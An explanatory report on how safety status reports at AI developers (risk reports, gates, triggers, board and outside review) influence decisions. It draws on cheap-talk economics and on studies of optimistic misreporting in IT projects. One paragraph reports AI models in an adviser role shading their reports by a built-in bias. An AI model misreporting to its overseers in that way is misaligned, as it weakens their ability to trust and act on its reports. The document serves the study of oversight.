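# How safety status reporting influences decisions inside AI developers

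## What safety status reports do AI developers write, and who acts on them?

Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, test each new model for dangerous abilities and write up the results. They also report on the protections around the model, accidents, broken rules, and the progress of their safety work. A *status report* is a statement of how safe a system is or how safety work is going, written regularly or in response to an event, for a reader who can make decisions based on it.

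A safety report's accuracy and its influence are separate questions, since executives can ignore an accurate report or act on a misleading one. Accuracy is a concern because most of these reports contain a *self-rating*, a grade that the people responsible for the work give to their own work. *Independent validation*, in which people who do not answer to the writers check that grade, is less common. Inaccurate and ignored reports are also problems outside AI. The World Bank has for decades compared the grades its staff give their own projects with those of independent evaluators, and management researchers have long studied what happens to bad news as it moves up a company. AI developers have a much shorter record. Anthropic first issued its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary rulebook for catastrophic risks, in September 2023, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*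 (2026) is already the eighth revision.

### The kinds of report

| Kind | Contents | When it appears | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability and safeguard assessments | Test results on what a model can do; evidence that the protections work | Before a release or a wider use | Safety officer or committee, then the chief executive |
| System card | Public account of one model's tests, behaviour and protections | With the release | Customers, researchers, regulators |
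| Risk report | Judgement of the overall risk from a developer's models | Every three to six months at Anthropic | Chief executive and safety officer |
| Incident or noncompliance report | What went wrong, or which rule someone broke | After the event | Executives; the board in serious cases |
| Board update | Summary of risks, plans and complaints | At intervals, or on request | Directors |
| Progress on published goals | The developer's grade for its own safety work | When a goal falls due or changes | Leadership; the public by pressure |
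| Outside grade or review | Outsiders' judgement of the developer or of its reports | After the outsiders have had access | Leadership; the public by pressure |

Staff write capability and safeguard assessments to inform a decision that has not yet been made. A system card comes out after the developer has decided to release the model, so it can change the next decision more easily than that one. Anthropic's Risk Reports share much of their content with its system cards, but they describe the company's position on a single date, up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic does not publish one with each new model.

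These reports are also long. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has more than sixty pages on a single danger, models that act against their developer's intentions in high-stakes settings. That assessment includes eight main claims, a list of limitations and a review of the argument by Claude, the company's own model. The summary of findings for the whole report is about four pages, so a good deal must depend on what the writers include in it.

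### The decisions at stake

Safety status reports could change five decisions at a developer: whether to start, continue or stop a training run; whether to let staff use a finished model, which now includes using it to help develop its successors; whether to release the model to customers; whether to limit, at release or later, who gets access and which requests the model will answer; and whether to move staff or computing power to safety work. Outsiders will find the last of these hardest to trace to any document. Managers who heed an unwelcome test result on a finished model must hold back something the company has already paid to train.

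Reports most easily miss decisions to use a model internally. When Anthropic starts using a model internally between two Risk Reports, it discusses in the next one whether that decision still looks reasonable. If it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), an archive of Anthropic's non-binding safety goals, records a goal on audits of a model's behaviour. Under that goal, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the company's scaling policy, "can (and usually will)" permit temporary internal use before the audit is complete. Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October 2026, and its notice contains no new rule on the timing of audits.

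### Gates and triggers

Developers can tie a report to a decision with a gate or a trigger. At a *gate*, work may not continue until a named person or body has approved it on the basis of a report. This ensures that someone reads the report, but leaves them free to decide. A *trigger* is a result, specified in advance, that requires a particular action when someone reports it. This leaves less discretion, provided someone is willing to declare that the trigger has been met. Many reports have neither, and include at most a *flag*, a mark that something needs attention.

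GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research institute, describes how Anthropic's policy originally worked. Each capability level required certain safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put them in place before reaching the next level. Later versions loosened both the test results that triggered action and the action itself. In October 2024, according to the policy's changelog, Anthropic turned its threshold for models that can replicate and adapt on their own into a checkpoint, so that reaching it required further tests instead of automatically raising the safeguards. Anthropic also replaced prespecified tests with a reasoned case that a model is still far enough from a threshold.

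The second change was reasonable because fixed tests can miss new dangers or raise an alarm too early. But without a fixed test, deciding whether a model has reached the threshold becomes a matter of judgement. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) conceded that ruling out that a model had reached its threshold for AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In Version 3.0, published two weeks later, Anthropic dropped its promise to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors did, and turned the most demanding safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry.

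The present threshold for automated research shows how much judgement a trigger can contain. Under version 3.4 Anthropic considers it met in either of two cases:

- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost.
- Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the rate it would see without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help.

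Doubling the rate of progress means making two normal years of progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computing power and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, which together multiply effective scale by 9. At double the rate, effective scale would multiply by 9 × 9, or 81, in a year. For the threshold to be met, Anthropic must also find it plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that the trend leads to still greater acceleration. The threshold is not met if AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes, so that overall progress holds steady.

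Anthropic has since declared that it is. *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article by Zinner and Beacon Bot (2026), quotes the determination from a company filing of 10 November 2026. Anthropic based it on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it has observed in current models. The determination does not trigger an automatic stop under the policy. Anthropic must obtain an outside review of any Risk Report that covers such models if it has redacted the public version so heavily that readers cannot judge the conclusions. It must delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, or strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have one has contained the risk better than it has. Otherwise, it may choose whether to pause.

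At the end of November, Anthropic added a waiting period that does not depend on any safety report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, a Reuters dispatch, describes a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. In the same announcement, chief executive Dario Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. The wait gives evaluators more time even if nobody has found a problem, but unless someone must approve the model when the 14 days end, it only delays this use of the model.

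### From the evaluator to the decision at Anthropic

Anthropic's own subject experts assess the risks and draft the Risk Report. Their draft can understate the risks without anyone intending it. A model will look weaker, and therefore safer, than it is if evaluators don't use techniques that draw out its best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that some of its tests had lacked such techniques. The experts also choose how to word results that fall close to a threshold.

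Colleagues, and usually trusted outsiders, then criticise the draft. Anthropic asks them to identify weaknesses in the method, gaps in the analysis and places that need more evidence. The writers don't have to revise the report in response, so a serious objection can be left out of the text. It is harder to suppress the objection entirely, because the internal comments are sent to senior staff with the report.

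The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report. They also make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on the development or deployment plans that depend on it. Bad news can be disregarded most openly at this step. The report has to explain whether the benefits justify the risks, so the two can acknowledge a serious risk and still proceed. Anthropic has no written rule for resolving disagreements between them. The officer also interprets the policy in doubtful cases and, with the chief executive, proposes changes to it.

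The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect some of the directors, receive the decision, the report and the internal comments after the decision is made. The policy gives them no routine veto, although directors keep their ordinary authority over the chief executive. Their explicit approval is necessary only when the case for going ahead relies in major part on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little to dangers that other developers' models create anyway. The policy does not specify who judges whether the argument plays a major role. Managers who want to avoid a vote therefore have a reason to argue instead that absolute risk is low, a claim about the evidence that is under the drafters' control. The trust can also request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

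Outside review comes late. Anthropic sends reviewers the report within a week of submitting it to the board and the trust, and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. By then the executives have normally decided. Anthropic wants to move towards finishing the outside review before the board's review, and may require this later. The policy lets reviewers publish anything except confidential information. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information from the text and let METR disclose that Anthropic had done so.

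Embedded evaluators, a newer kind of reader, may see the evidence earlier. They are outsiders who are meant to have access like that of employees, and Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the commitment but argues that developers are withholding part of the promised access to protect their intellectual property. He also asks who will judge whether a risk report is good enough, a power that access alone does not give evaluators.

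At least 200 employees receive the complete Risk Report, and everyone with regular clearance receives a version with minimal redactions. Any employee who suspects a breach of the policy can bypass the chain and report it, anonymously if they prefer, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint concerns the officer, a board member must be among the recipients. The board gets quarterly updates on these noncompliance reports and prompt notice of any substantiated breach that involves a material safety risk. The channel covers only breaches, so it does not cover a decision that an employee considers reckless if the executives followed every required step.

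How far all this binds Anthropic is disputed. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argued that the February version depended on trusting Anthropic, which could rewrite it at any time, though he counted the regular Risk Reports and the sign-offs among its more substantial parts. The trust gained its powers over outside review in April, after his criticism, but they don't resolve his main objection. The board must approve any change to the policy, in consultation with the trust, but no one outside the company's own structure has to agree.

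### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI. In each area, a model has High capability if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and Critical capability if it could open new ones. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. As at Anthropic, these requirements take effect only once someone has concluded that the model is at that level.

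Evaluators begin with quick tests that they can run often, follow up with slower and more detailed studies if needed, and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. Here too, the choice of tests and the effort put into them can make the results look less worrying. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI safety leaders, which assesses whether the model has reached a threshold or needs more study. If the model has reached one, staff write a Safeguards Report on the ways it could cause severe harm and the evidence that the protections work. The group then advises on whether the remaining risk is low enough. Its members see the evidence in more detail than anyone above them, but they are employees and can only make recommendations.

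OpenAI's chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision and may reject the group's advice. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision. OpenAI's board therefore has a clearer power to overrule decisions than Anthropic's policy gives its board, but directors can use it only if they learn of a problem in time. OpenAI also reserves the right to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it publicly acknowledges the change and finds that overall risk does not meaningfully rise.

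Under the 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, staff prepare a response plan when early warning tests suggest that a model may be nearing a "critical capability level". If the decision concerns a release, they also prepare an argument that the model is safe enough. Internal corporate governance bodies are responsible for approval, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI assign the final decision to their chief executives.

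## When can a report change a decision?

A safety report has influence if someone decides differently because of it. Showing this requires knowing what that person would have decided without the report, which nobody can observe directly. People who study how governments use research have the same difficulty, and they have also found that a report can matter without changing any decision an outsider could identify.

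### Kinds of use

Alkin and King's *The Historical Development of Evaluation Use* describes three ways people use the findings of an evaluation. In *instrumental use*, the findings change a particular decision, as when executives postpone a release because a safeguard failed its tests. In *conceptual use*, the findings change how readers understand a problem. The executives might release the model on schedule but stop trusting that kind of safeguard, and pay for a different one the following year. In *symbolic use*, people cite the findings to justify a decision they have already made, or to show that they followed a procedure. Researchers later added *process use*, the effect of taking part in an evaluation. An engineer who spends a week attacking a safeguard may build a better one next time, even if no executive reads the results.

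Early researchers looked mainly for instrumental use. According to Patton, who wrote a textbook on making evaluations useful, they counted only immediate, concrete and observable effects on specific decisions. Carol Weiss argued in a 1977 article that officials use research more to understand a problem than to find a solution. Conaway, who recommends the article to educators, thinks this conceptual use is probably far more common than instrumental use. In *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979), Weiss distinguished seven ways of thinking about research use and suggested that social scientists who understood them would be less disappointed by the impact of their work.

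Instrumental use is hard to find partly because there may be no single decision to change. Weiss observed in a later article that many policies take shape over time in many offices, where officials do their jobs without conscious reflection. Similarly, a few researchers at an AI developer might try a new model, their colleagues ask for access, and after a month most of the engineering staff depend on it, although nobody decided that they should. A gate helps because it creates a point at which someone has to say yes or no.

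Weiss found that policymakers also listen to evaluators to justify their policies and to show that they are knowledgeable and modern. This symbolic use is easily mistaken for influence. When a company cites a favourable risk report in a model's release announcement, readers can't tell from the announcement whether the company waited for the report before deciding to release the model or had fixed the release date months earlier.

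A dated record of the plan from before the report arrived would help show whether the report changed the decision. Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 1 June, receives a report on 20 May that a safeguard doesn't work, and releases the model on 1 July with a new safeguard. The change of plan is good evidence that the report had an influence, unless the company was also short of computing power in June and would have waited anyway. The new safeguard is better evidence than the delay, because a shortage of computing power would not explain it.

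A decision that stays the same is harder to interpret. Executives who approve a model after a reassuring report may have been ready to stop it after a bad one, in which case the report served its purpose. A long series of approvals with no refusals gives more reason to suspect that the reports have no influence, but staff who expect a strict reader may fix problems before they write anything down. The report's effect would then appear in changes to the model during the preceding weeks, not in the final decision.

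### The value of information

It is easier to determine whether a report *could* change a decision, and one can do so before anyone writes it. Information has value to a decision-maker only if some possible result would lead them to act differently. Doctors use this rule to decide whether to order a test. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests*, a chapter from a book on medical technology, describes a patient whose chest pain indicates a 90% probability of heart disease. An abnormal exercise test would raise this to 98%, and a normal one would lower it to 76%. Most doctors would start treatment at a probability well below 76%, so they would treat this patient whatever the result and don't need the test to decide on treatment.

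The rule depends on a *threshold*, the probability above which it is better to act than to wait. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives such thresholds from the benefits and risks of treatment and the reliability and risks of the test. In the basic calculation, B is the benefit of acting when something is wrong, H is the harm of acting when nothing is wrong, and p is the probability that something is wrong. Acting is better than waiting when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, or equivalently when p is greater than H/(B + H). If B is one and a half times H, the threshold is 1/2.5, or 40%.

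Suppose a manager with that threshold oversees 4,000 projects, of which 1,000 will fail. Her staff flag 17% of the failing projects, a rate taken from the World Bank's experience with its own projects. They also wrongly flag 5% of the sound ones. Both the 5% and the 25% failure rate are assumptions. This gives 170 flags on failing projects and 150 on sound ones, so a flagged project has about a 53% chance of failing (170 in 320). Of the 3,680 projects without a flag, 830 will fail, or about 22.6%. The table compares these results with those of staff who flag 45% of failing projects.

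| | Staff catch 17% of failures | Staff catch 45% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on failing projects | 170 | 450 |
| Flags on sound projects | 150 | 150 |
| Chance of failure with a flag | 53% | 75% |
| Chance of failure without a flag | 22.6% | 16.2% |
| Share of projects in which the manager intervenes | 8% | 15% |
| Share of failures she misses | 83% | 55% |

In the first case, the manager reads every report and acts on every flag, but still misses 83% of the failures. An auditor who saw only the failures might conclude that she ignores her staff. She learns very little from the absence of a flag, because it lowers the chance of failure only from 25% to 22.6%. If we count the harm of one needless intervention as 1, acting on the flags is worth 105 more than never intervening (170 × 1.5 − 150). Perfect flags would be worth 1,500. If the staff caught 45% of failures and raised the same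 number of false alarms, the value would rise fivefold to 525.

A manager can also be right to ignore the flags. If intervening makes sense only when the chance of failure is at least 60%, she should not act on the weaker flags, which indicate a 53% chance, but she should act on the better ones, which indicate 75%. Whether a reader was wrong to pass over a warning therefore depends on how much it should have raised her estimate of the risk.

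Suppose that she acts on only half the flags, for no good reason. With the weaker flags, she reaches 8.5% of the failing projects, and she would reach 17% if she acted on every flag. If she still acts on only half but her staff catch 45% of failures, she reaches 22.5%. In this example, improving detection helps more than getting her to act on every flag, although that would change if her staff already caught most failures.

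How much a flag matters also depends on what its reader believed beforehand. The weaker flags multiply the odds of failure by 17/5, or 3.4. If the manager's threshold for intervening is a 40% probability of failure, these flags can change her decision only if she starts with a probability between about 16% and 43%. Below that range she wouldn't intervene even with a flag, and above it she would intervene without one.

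The harm from an AI model may be unlikely but very severe, which makes the threshold for holding it back much lower. Suppose executives think that a model has a 2% chance of being dangerous, and that releasing a dangerous model is so much worse than holding back a safe one that they should hold it back if the chance is above 1%. They should then hold the model back unless a report lowers their estimate to 1% or less. A test that catches 17% of dangerous models, with the same rate of false alarms, isn't enough, because a clean result lowers the chance only to about 1.8%. Even a test that catches 45% leaves it at about 1.2%. To justify a release, the test would have to catch about 53%. A developer that relies on reassuring reports therefore needs to know how often its tests miss dangerous models, which is hard to measure with few confirmed examples.

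These calculations assume that tests perform equally well at every stage and that the errors of a second test are independent of the first's. The medical chapter warns that both assumptions can fail. A test may miss a disease early on that it would catch later. Two safety tests that use the same method to draw out a model's abilities will probably miss the same things, so a second clean result adds less evidence than calculated.

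### A biased adviser

So far the staff have flagged whatever they found, but people who write reports often care about the decision and may choose their words to influence it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that when an informed adviser and a decision-maker want slightly different things, the adviser can, in equilibrium, convey only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, corrected errors in the proof that such equilibria exist and confirmed the theorem.

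The simplest version of the model fits a safety team that advises executives. The team knows how much caution an AI model needs, on a scale from 0 (release it freely) to 1 (shelve it). The executives know only that every value is equally likely. They read the team's report and choose a level of caution. They want it to match the true value, while the team wants it to be higher than the true value by a fixed amount b, the team's bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen level and the level it wants. Both sides know b, writing the report adds nothing to either side's loss, and nobody can check the report. Economists call such communication *cheap talk*.

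The team can't credibly report exact figures under these conditions. Suppose b is 0.1 and the true value is 0.5. The team would like the executives to choose 0.6, so it would report 0.6 if they believed its figures. If they learned to subtract 0.1, the team would have a reason to report 0.7, and so on.

A coarser report can still be credible. Suppose the team reports only whether the true value is below a dividing point t ("low") or above it ("high").

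1. After "low", the executives know that the value lies between 0 and t. Their best choice is the midpoint, t/2.
2. After "high", it lies between t and 1, and their best choice is (t + 1)/2.
3. If the true value is exactly t, the team must be indifferent between the two reports. Otherwise, with values slightly to one side of t, it would do better to send the wrong one.
4. The team is indifferent when its own ideal, t + b, is halfway between the two choices. Halfway is t/2 + 1/4, so t + b = t/2 + 1/4, and t = 1/2 − 2b.

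With b = 0.1, the dividing point is 0.3 and the executives choose either 0.15 or 0.65. A team that sees a true value of 0.29 wants the executives to choose 0.39, which is slightly closer to 0.15, so it honestly reports "low". At 0.31 it wants 0.41, which is slightly closer to 0.65, so it honestly reports "high". With b = 0.25, the dividing point falls to 0, so the team would always report "high" and the executives would learn nothing.

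With more than two levels, the same indifference condition makes each range 4b longer than the one below it. The total length of N ranges is therefore N times the shortest range, plus 2N(N − 1)b. This total must equal 1, the length of the whole scale, so N levels are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. At b = 0.1, this product is 0.4 for two levels and 1.2 for three, so the report can have at most two levels. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) calculates the ranges for several other biases. The last column of the table shows how much the report reduces the executives' expected squared error, compared with having no report.

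| Bias b | Most levels possible | Dividing points | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 | 96% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.010, 0.180, 0.510 | 84% |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.347 | 68% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.300 | 63% |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.260 | 58% |
| 0.25 | 1 | none | 0% |

A safety team known to favour caution can convey fairly small differences in how reassured it is, but executives struggle to tell its more serious alarms from its milder ones because they expect it to sound alarmed. When staff grade their own safeguards and want more freedom for the model, readers can distinguish between their admissions of trouble much better than between their claims of success.

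The team's reputation for bias hurts the team as well as the executives. With b = 0.1, the executives' expected loss is about 0.031 and the team's is about 0.041. If the team could commit to reporting the exact value, the executives' loss would fall to zero and the team's to 0.01. A safety team that wants more caution than its bosses therefore has a reason to welcome independent checks on its reports.

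The executives might also do better by letting the team choose the level of caution instead of asking for its advice. The team would always choose a level 0.1 higher than the executives want, but their loss would be 0.01, a third of what they lose by relying on its report. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) compares cheap talk with a decision-maker who commits in advance to a rule for acting on the advice. Under such a rule, limiting the adviser's discretion works well when the conflict of interest is small. A trigger is this kind of commitment, provided the executives can't cancel it when the result arrives.

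These numbers are upper limits on what the team can convey. Every version of the model also has an equilibrium in which the executives ignore all reports and the team, knowing this, puts nothing useful in them. Neither side can improve matters alone. Both would prefer the most informative equilibrium, and Jain and Roy take this as a reason to expect it. But a company whose executives have stopped reading safety reports may stay in the uninformative equilibrium for some time, even if the bias is small.

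Jain and Roy also show that an adviser's bias can depend on other news. In their model, a regional manager advises headquarters on local conditions and wants to expand more than headquarters does, especially when demand is strong. In one example, where a study fully reveals future demand, the manager can communicate five distinctions about local conditions after weak-demand news but none after strong-demand news. *Value-of-Information*, a set of teaching notes, gives the usual rule that free information can't make a decision-maker worse off, but that rule assumes the information leaves the decision-maker's other sources unchanged. Here, the study changes how much headquarters can learn from the manager. At an AI developer, the prospect of a very profitable release might similarly widen the gap between what safety staff and executives want, making warnings less credible just when the pressure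 to release is greatest.

### Where the model fits a safety team

The cheap talk model describes judgements that nobody can settle well, such as how much risk remains after all the tests. It fits best when the writers make a recommendation and someone else decides, as with OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. At Anthropic, the two officials who approve the Risk Report act on the drafters' advice and also advise the board, so bias can enter at both stages. In a related economic model of boards, friendlier directors learn more from managers.

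Colleagues can check many of the claims in a safety report, for example by rerunning a test from its logs. Economists model such cases by assuming that advisers can withhold information but can't lie. Under favourable conditions, the advisers end up revealing everything. A team with excellent results will publish them, so readers who see no results assume that they are less than excellent. A team with good results then has a reason to publish too, and so on down to the worst. This reasoning fails if readers don't know which tests the team ran, because they can't tell a withheld result from a test that was never run.

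Lying may also carry a penalty. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) adds a second channel to the model, in which misreporting is penalized. As the penalty becomes very small, the model approaches pure cheap talk. A false statement about whether a test took place could get an employee fired, but few people are fired for describing a moderate risk as low.

Safety teams also report to the same executives repeatedly. A team that exaggerates one quarter may be ignored the next, which should discourage exaggeration if the executives can eventually compare its reports with what happened. They often can for ordinary failures, but warnings of a catastrophe are hard to check, because no catastrophe follows either a groundless warning or one that led to effective precautions.

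A second adviser can help too. *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk* (2021) describes an equilibrium in which two experts report truthfully because the decision-maker can compare their accounts. However, the experts also choose what to investigate, and they choose what suits them best. At an AI developer, a second team may therefore keep the first honest about its results without correcting a slanted selection of tests.

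People are often more honest than the model predicts. Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which subjects conveyed less as their interests diverged, but often still conveyed more than the most informative equilibrium allows. They also gave the adviser's role to eight AI models, which were even more candid. Most of them reported the true value plus their bias, even when told to maximise their own payoff, so a reader who knew the bias could subtract it and recover the truth. However, the simulated reader had already learned how each AI model reported, so vagueness would not have benefited the adviser. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how AI advisers would behave where vagueness does benefit them.

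## Why are status reports too favourable, and why is bad news passed over?

Researchers have studied two failures in information-technology (IT) projects that could also affect safety reporting. People who build a system may report that the work is going better than they know it is, and senior managers may disregard accurate reports.

HealthCare.gov, the US government's health insurance website, seems to have suffered from both overly favourable reports and neglected warnings. *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review, recounts that a consulting firm gave a clear warning in late March 2013 and that some senior White House officials heard about it in April. Yet some members of Congress complained that they were still being told in September that the project was on track. The site opened on 1 October, and users struggled with it for weeks.

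### How often managers shade their reports

In 2007, Snow, Keil and Wallace estimated that software project managers write biased reports 60% of the time, and that the bias is about twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic. This implies that about 40% of reports are too optimistic, 20% are too pessimistic and 40% are unbiased. The 60% figure is an informed estimate rather than a count of false reports. *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014) says it came from a simulation model that drew on the opinions of a few risk experts and a sample of 56 managers, and that it applies to high-risk projects. MIT Sloan Management Review instead traces it to the records of 56 experienced managers, but the 2014 account is probably more accurate because Keil worked on the original study.

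A manager can misjudge how a project is doing, and can then write a report that is more or less favourable than that judgment. Snow et al. concluded that pessimists give the most accurate reports, because their negative slant offsets their errors in assessing the project. This would make sense if managers overlook problems more often than they imagine them.

A mixture of too optimistic and too pessimistic reports is harder to correct for than a known bias. In the cheap talk model, executives know exactly how biased their adviser is and can allow for it. An executive who knows only that 40% of reports are too optimistic and 20% too pessimistic can't correct any single report, because she doesn't know which kind she is reading.

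### Why people hold back bad news

Employees want their superiors to think they are competent, and reporting bad news about their own work threatens that. One project worker told researchers that he had written many reports and escalated the problems as far as he could, until his managers took him to lunch and told him they no longer needed him. Colleagues who see this learn not to report problems themselves.

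People are often more tempted to delay reporting a problem than to lie about it. In an experiment by Park, Im and Keil, people were less likely to report a problem if they believed that they, rather than an outside contractor, were responsible for it, or if they thought there was enough time to fix it. Waiting can be sensible, since an executive who heard about every fault as soon as someone found it would have little time for other work. But the person deciding whether there is time to fix a fault is often the one who would look bad if others learned of it.

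Reporting also depends on the people around the reporter. Smith, Thompson and Iacovou surveyed about 250 team members on state government projects. Those who described their workplace as one where people look after themselves were more likely to misreport, and those who said that colleagues followed rules or professional codes were less likely to. Workplaces within one large organisation could differ in this respect. People who liked taking risks or had high career ambitions also misreported more. These findings rely on what people said about themselves, and someone who misreports may call the workplace selfish as an excuse.

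Project managers find it harder to be candid when a project has a powerful sponsor. Companies often put a senior executive in charge of a major project to secure money and attention for it. In a survey of project managers, Iacovou, Thompson and Smith found that the executive's power over a manager's career was strongly associated with optimistic reporting. Managers misreported less when they trusted the executive and when the executive communicated well with them. In another study, managers said they would be less willing to report the truth about a project that a senior manager had thought up and repeatedly championed. MIT Sloan Management Review recommends that project managers also report to a separate office whose head has less power over them, and that executives ask people at several levels whether the official account is right.

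### Softening from one manager to the next

A report may pass through several managers before it reaches anyone who can stop the work. Suppose each manager rates the project green, yellow or red and, as in the 60% estimate, improves the colour by one step 40% of the time, worsens it by one step 20% of the time, and otherwise passes it on unchanged. A red project can't get a worse colour, so the first manager leaves it red 60% of the time. The table shows the ratings for a project that is really red.

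| Colour in the report | After one manager | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 60% | 44% | 34% |
| Yellow | 40% | 40% | 37% |
| Green | 0% | 16% | 29% |

After a report passes through three managers, a project in serious trouble appears green almost as often as red, although no manager changes the rating by more than one step. The example assumes that each manager adjusts the rating independently. In a real company, managers might correct for each other's habits, or they might all be trying to please the same executive.

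Sending the original evidence upwards along with the summary prevents some of this loss. Anthropic partly does this with colleagues' comments on its Risk Reports.

### The federal IT Dashboard

The US government publishes risk ratings for its large IT projects, or "investments", on a website called the IT Dashboard. Each agency's chief information officer rates its investments, and the site turns the ratings into green, yellow or red. In its report *IT Dashboard* (2016), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked the April 2015 ratings of 95 investments that were spending most of their money on development, across 15 agencies. Its auditors scored each investment's risk using the project team's own list of risks, together with cost and schedule data, briefings and earlier audits, and compared the result with the agency's rating.

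GAO found more risk than the agency did in 60 cases, the same in 22 and less in 13. The following table is based on GAO's counts for each colour.

| | GAO: green | GAO: yellow | GAO: red | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency: green | 10 | 28 | 23 | 61 |
| Agency: yellow | 5 | 8 | 9 | 22 |
| Agency: red | 0 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Total | 15 | 44 | 36 | 95 |

Of the 36 investments that GAO rated red, the agencies rated only 4 red and 23 green. GAO rated 38% of all the investments red, and the same share of those the agencies rated green. An official looking for the investments that GAO rated red would therefore have done about as well by choosing at random as by following the agencies' ratings.

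The agencies' files already contained much of the missing information. A Treasury payment system had a green rating even though its team had scored 20 of its 26 risks as high. The Department of Homeland Security gave a green rating to a communications project whose team had listed two risks as likely, severe and capable of making it fail. Officials defended such ratings by saying that the teams had managed their risks well so far, or that every project faced such risks.

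The chief information officers' more favourable ratings may sometimes have been right. Homeland Security officials told GAO that teams may inflate risk scores to get management's attention, which would make GAO's assessments overstate the risk. GAO also acknowledged that a chief information officer may know things that are not in the files. The Department of Defense regards all its major investments as inherently risky and rates them relative to one another, so a green rating there means something different from a green rating at another agency.

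Carelessness and poor procedures account for part of the gap. Agencies had not updated 40 of the 95 ratings that month, and GAO agreed with only 5 of those. But it agreed with only 17 of the 55 updated ratings, so outdated ratings can't explain the whole gap. Six agencies checked whether a project had a risk plan and current paperwork, but did not assess the risks themselves, and a seventh left risk out of its ratings. A developer could make the same mistake by reporting that staff had completed every required safety test without saying what the tests had found.

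An earlier GAO review, from 2013, had more favourable results, with 53 of 80 ratings consistent with the evidence, 20 partly consistent and 7 inconsistent. The two reviews covered different samples, so the difference does not necessarily mean that reporting got worse. GAO had also found in 2012 that the Department of Defense considered how likely a rating was to prompt a review by the White House budget office. The department had not rated any investment red in almost three years. People have a reason to avoid giving a bad rating when it brings scrutiny, and this is a risk with any trigger that depends on a self-rating.

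GAO recommended 25 improvements to the ratings in 2016. Agencies had fully carried out 14 of them by December 2018, according to GAO's *Improving the Management of IT Acquisitions and Operations*.

### When auditors make concealment worse

Using auditors to correct overly favourable reports can give people more reason to hide problems. Keil and colleagues studied nine projects in a US state where an oversight board could cut off a project's funding by withdrawing its certification. They interviewed 95 people, including project staff, users, contractors and auditors. When the researchers chose the projects, the board considered eight of the nine to be in good order. The researchers found some misreporting in eight of the nine.

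They describe a cycle in which project managers told auditors as little as possible because they thought the auditors' questions were unfair or useless. The auditors noticed the gaps, decided that the managers were incompetent or dishonest, and asked more questions, which made the managers even more guarded. On the largest project, one manager told the auditors that he had no schedule for extending the system to more counties. He had planned the order of the counties but not the dates, and he had decided to answer only the exact question.

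Few of the tactics required an outright lie:

- One team included training figures from which a careful reader could work out that it would miss its deadline, but did not mark this as a risk.
- Another met its delivery dates by quietly removing features from each release.
- A third reported a project as complete and moved the unfinished work into new "phases" too small for the board to oversee.
- On another project, staff reported contractors' budgeted hourly rate of $60 whatever they were really paying.

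A reader who checked each sentence in such reports might find hardly anything false. Validation therefore has to cover what the writers left out and how they defined the work, as well as the results they presented.

On the one project without misreporting, the auditors had insisted on attending monthly meetings. This angered the managers at first, but the two sides then agreed on what the auditors expected. Close scrutiny evidently did not prevent honest reporting there. Misreporting on the other projects seems to have resulted from scrutiny that managers considered arbitrary, sometimes delivered as criticism in front of up to 50 people.

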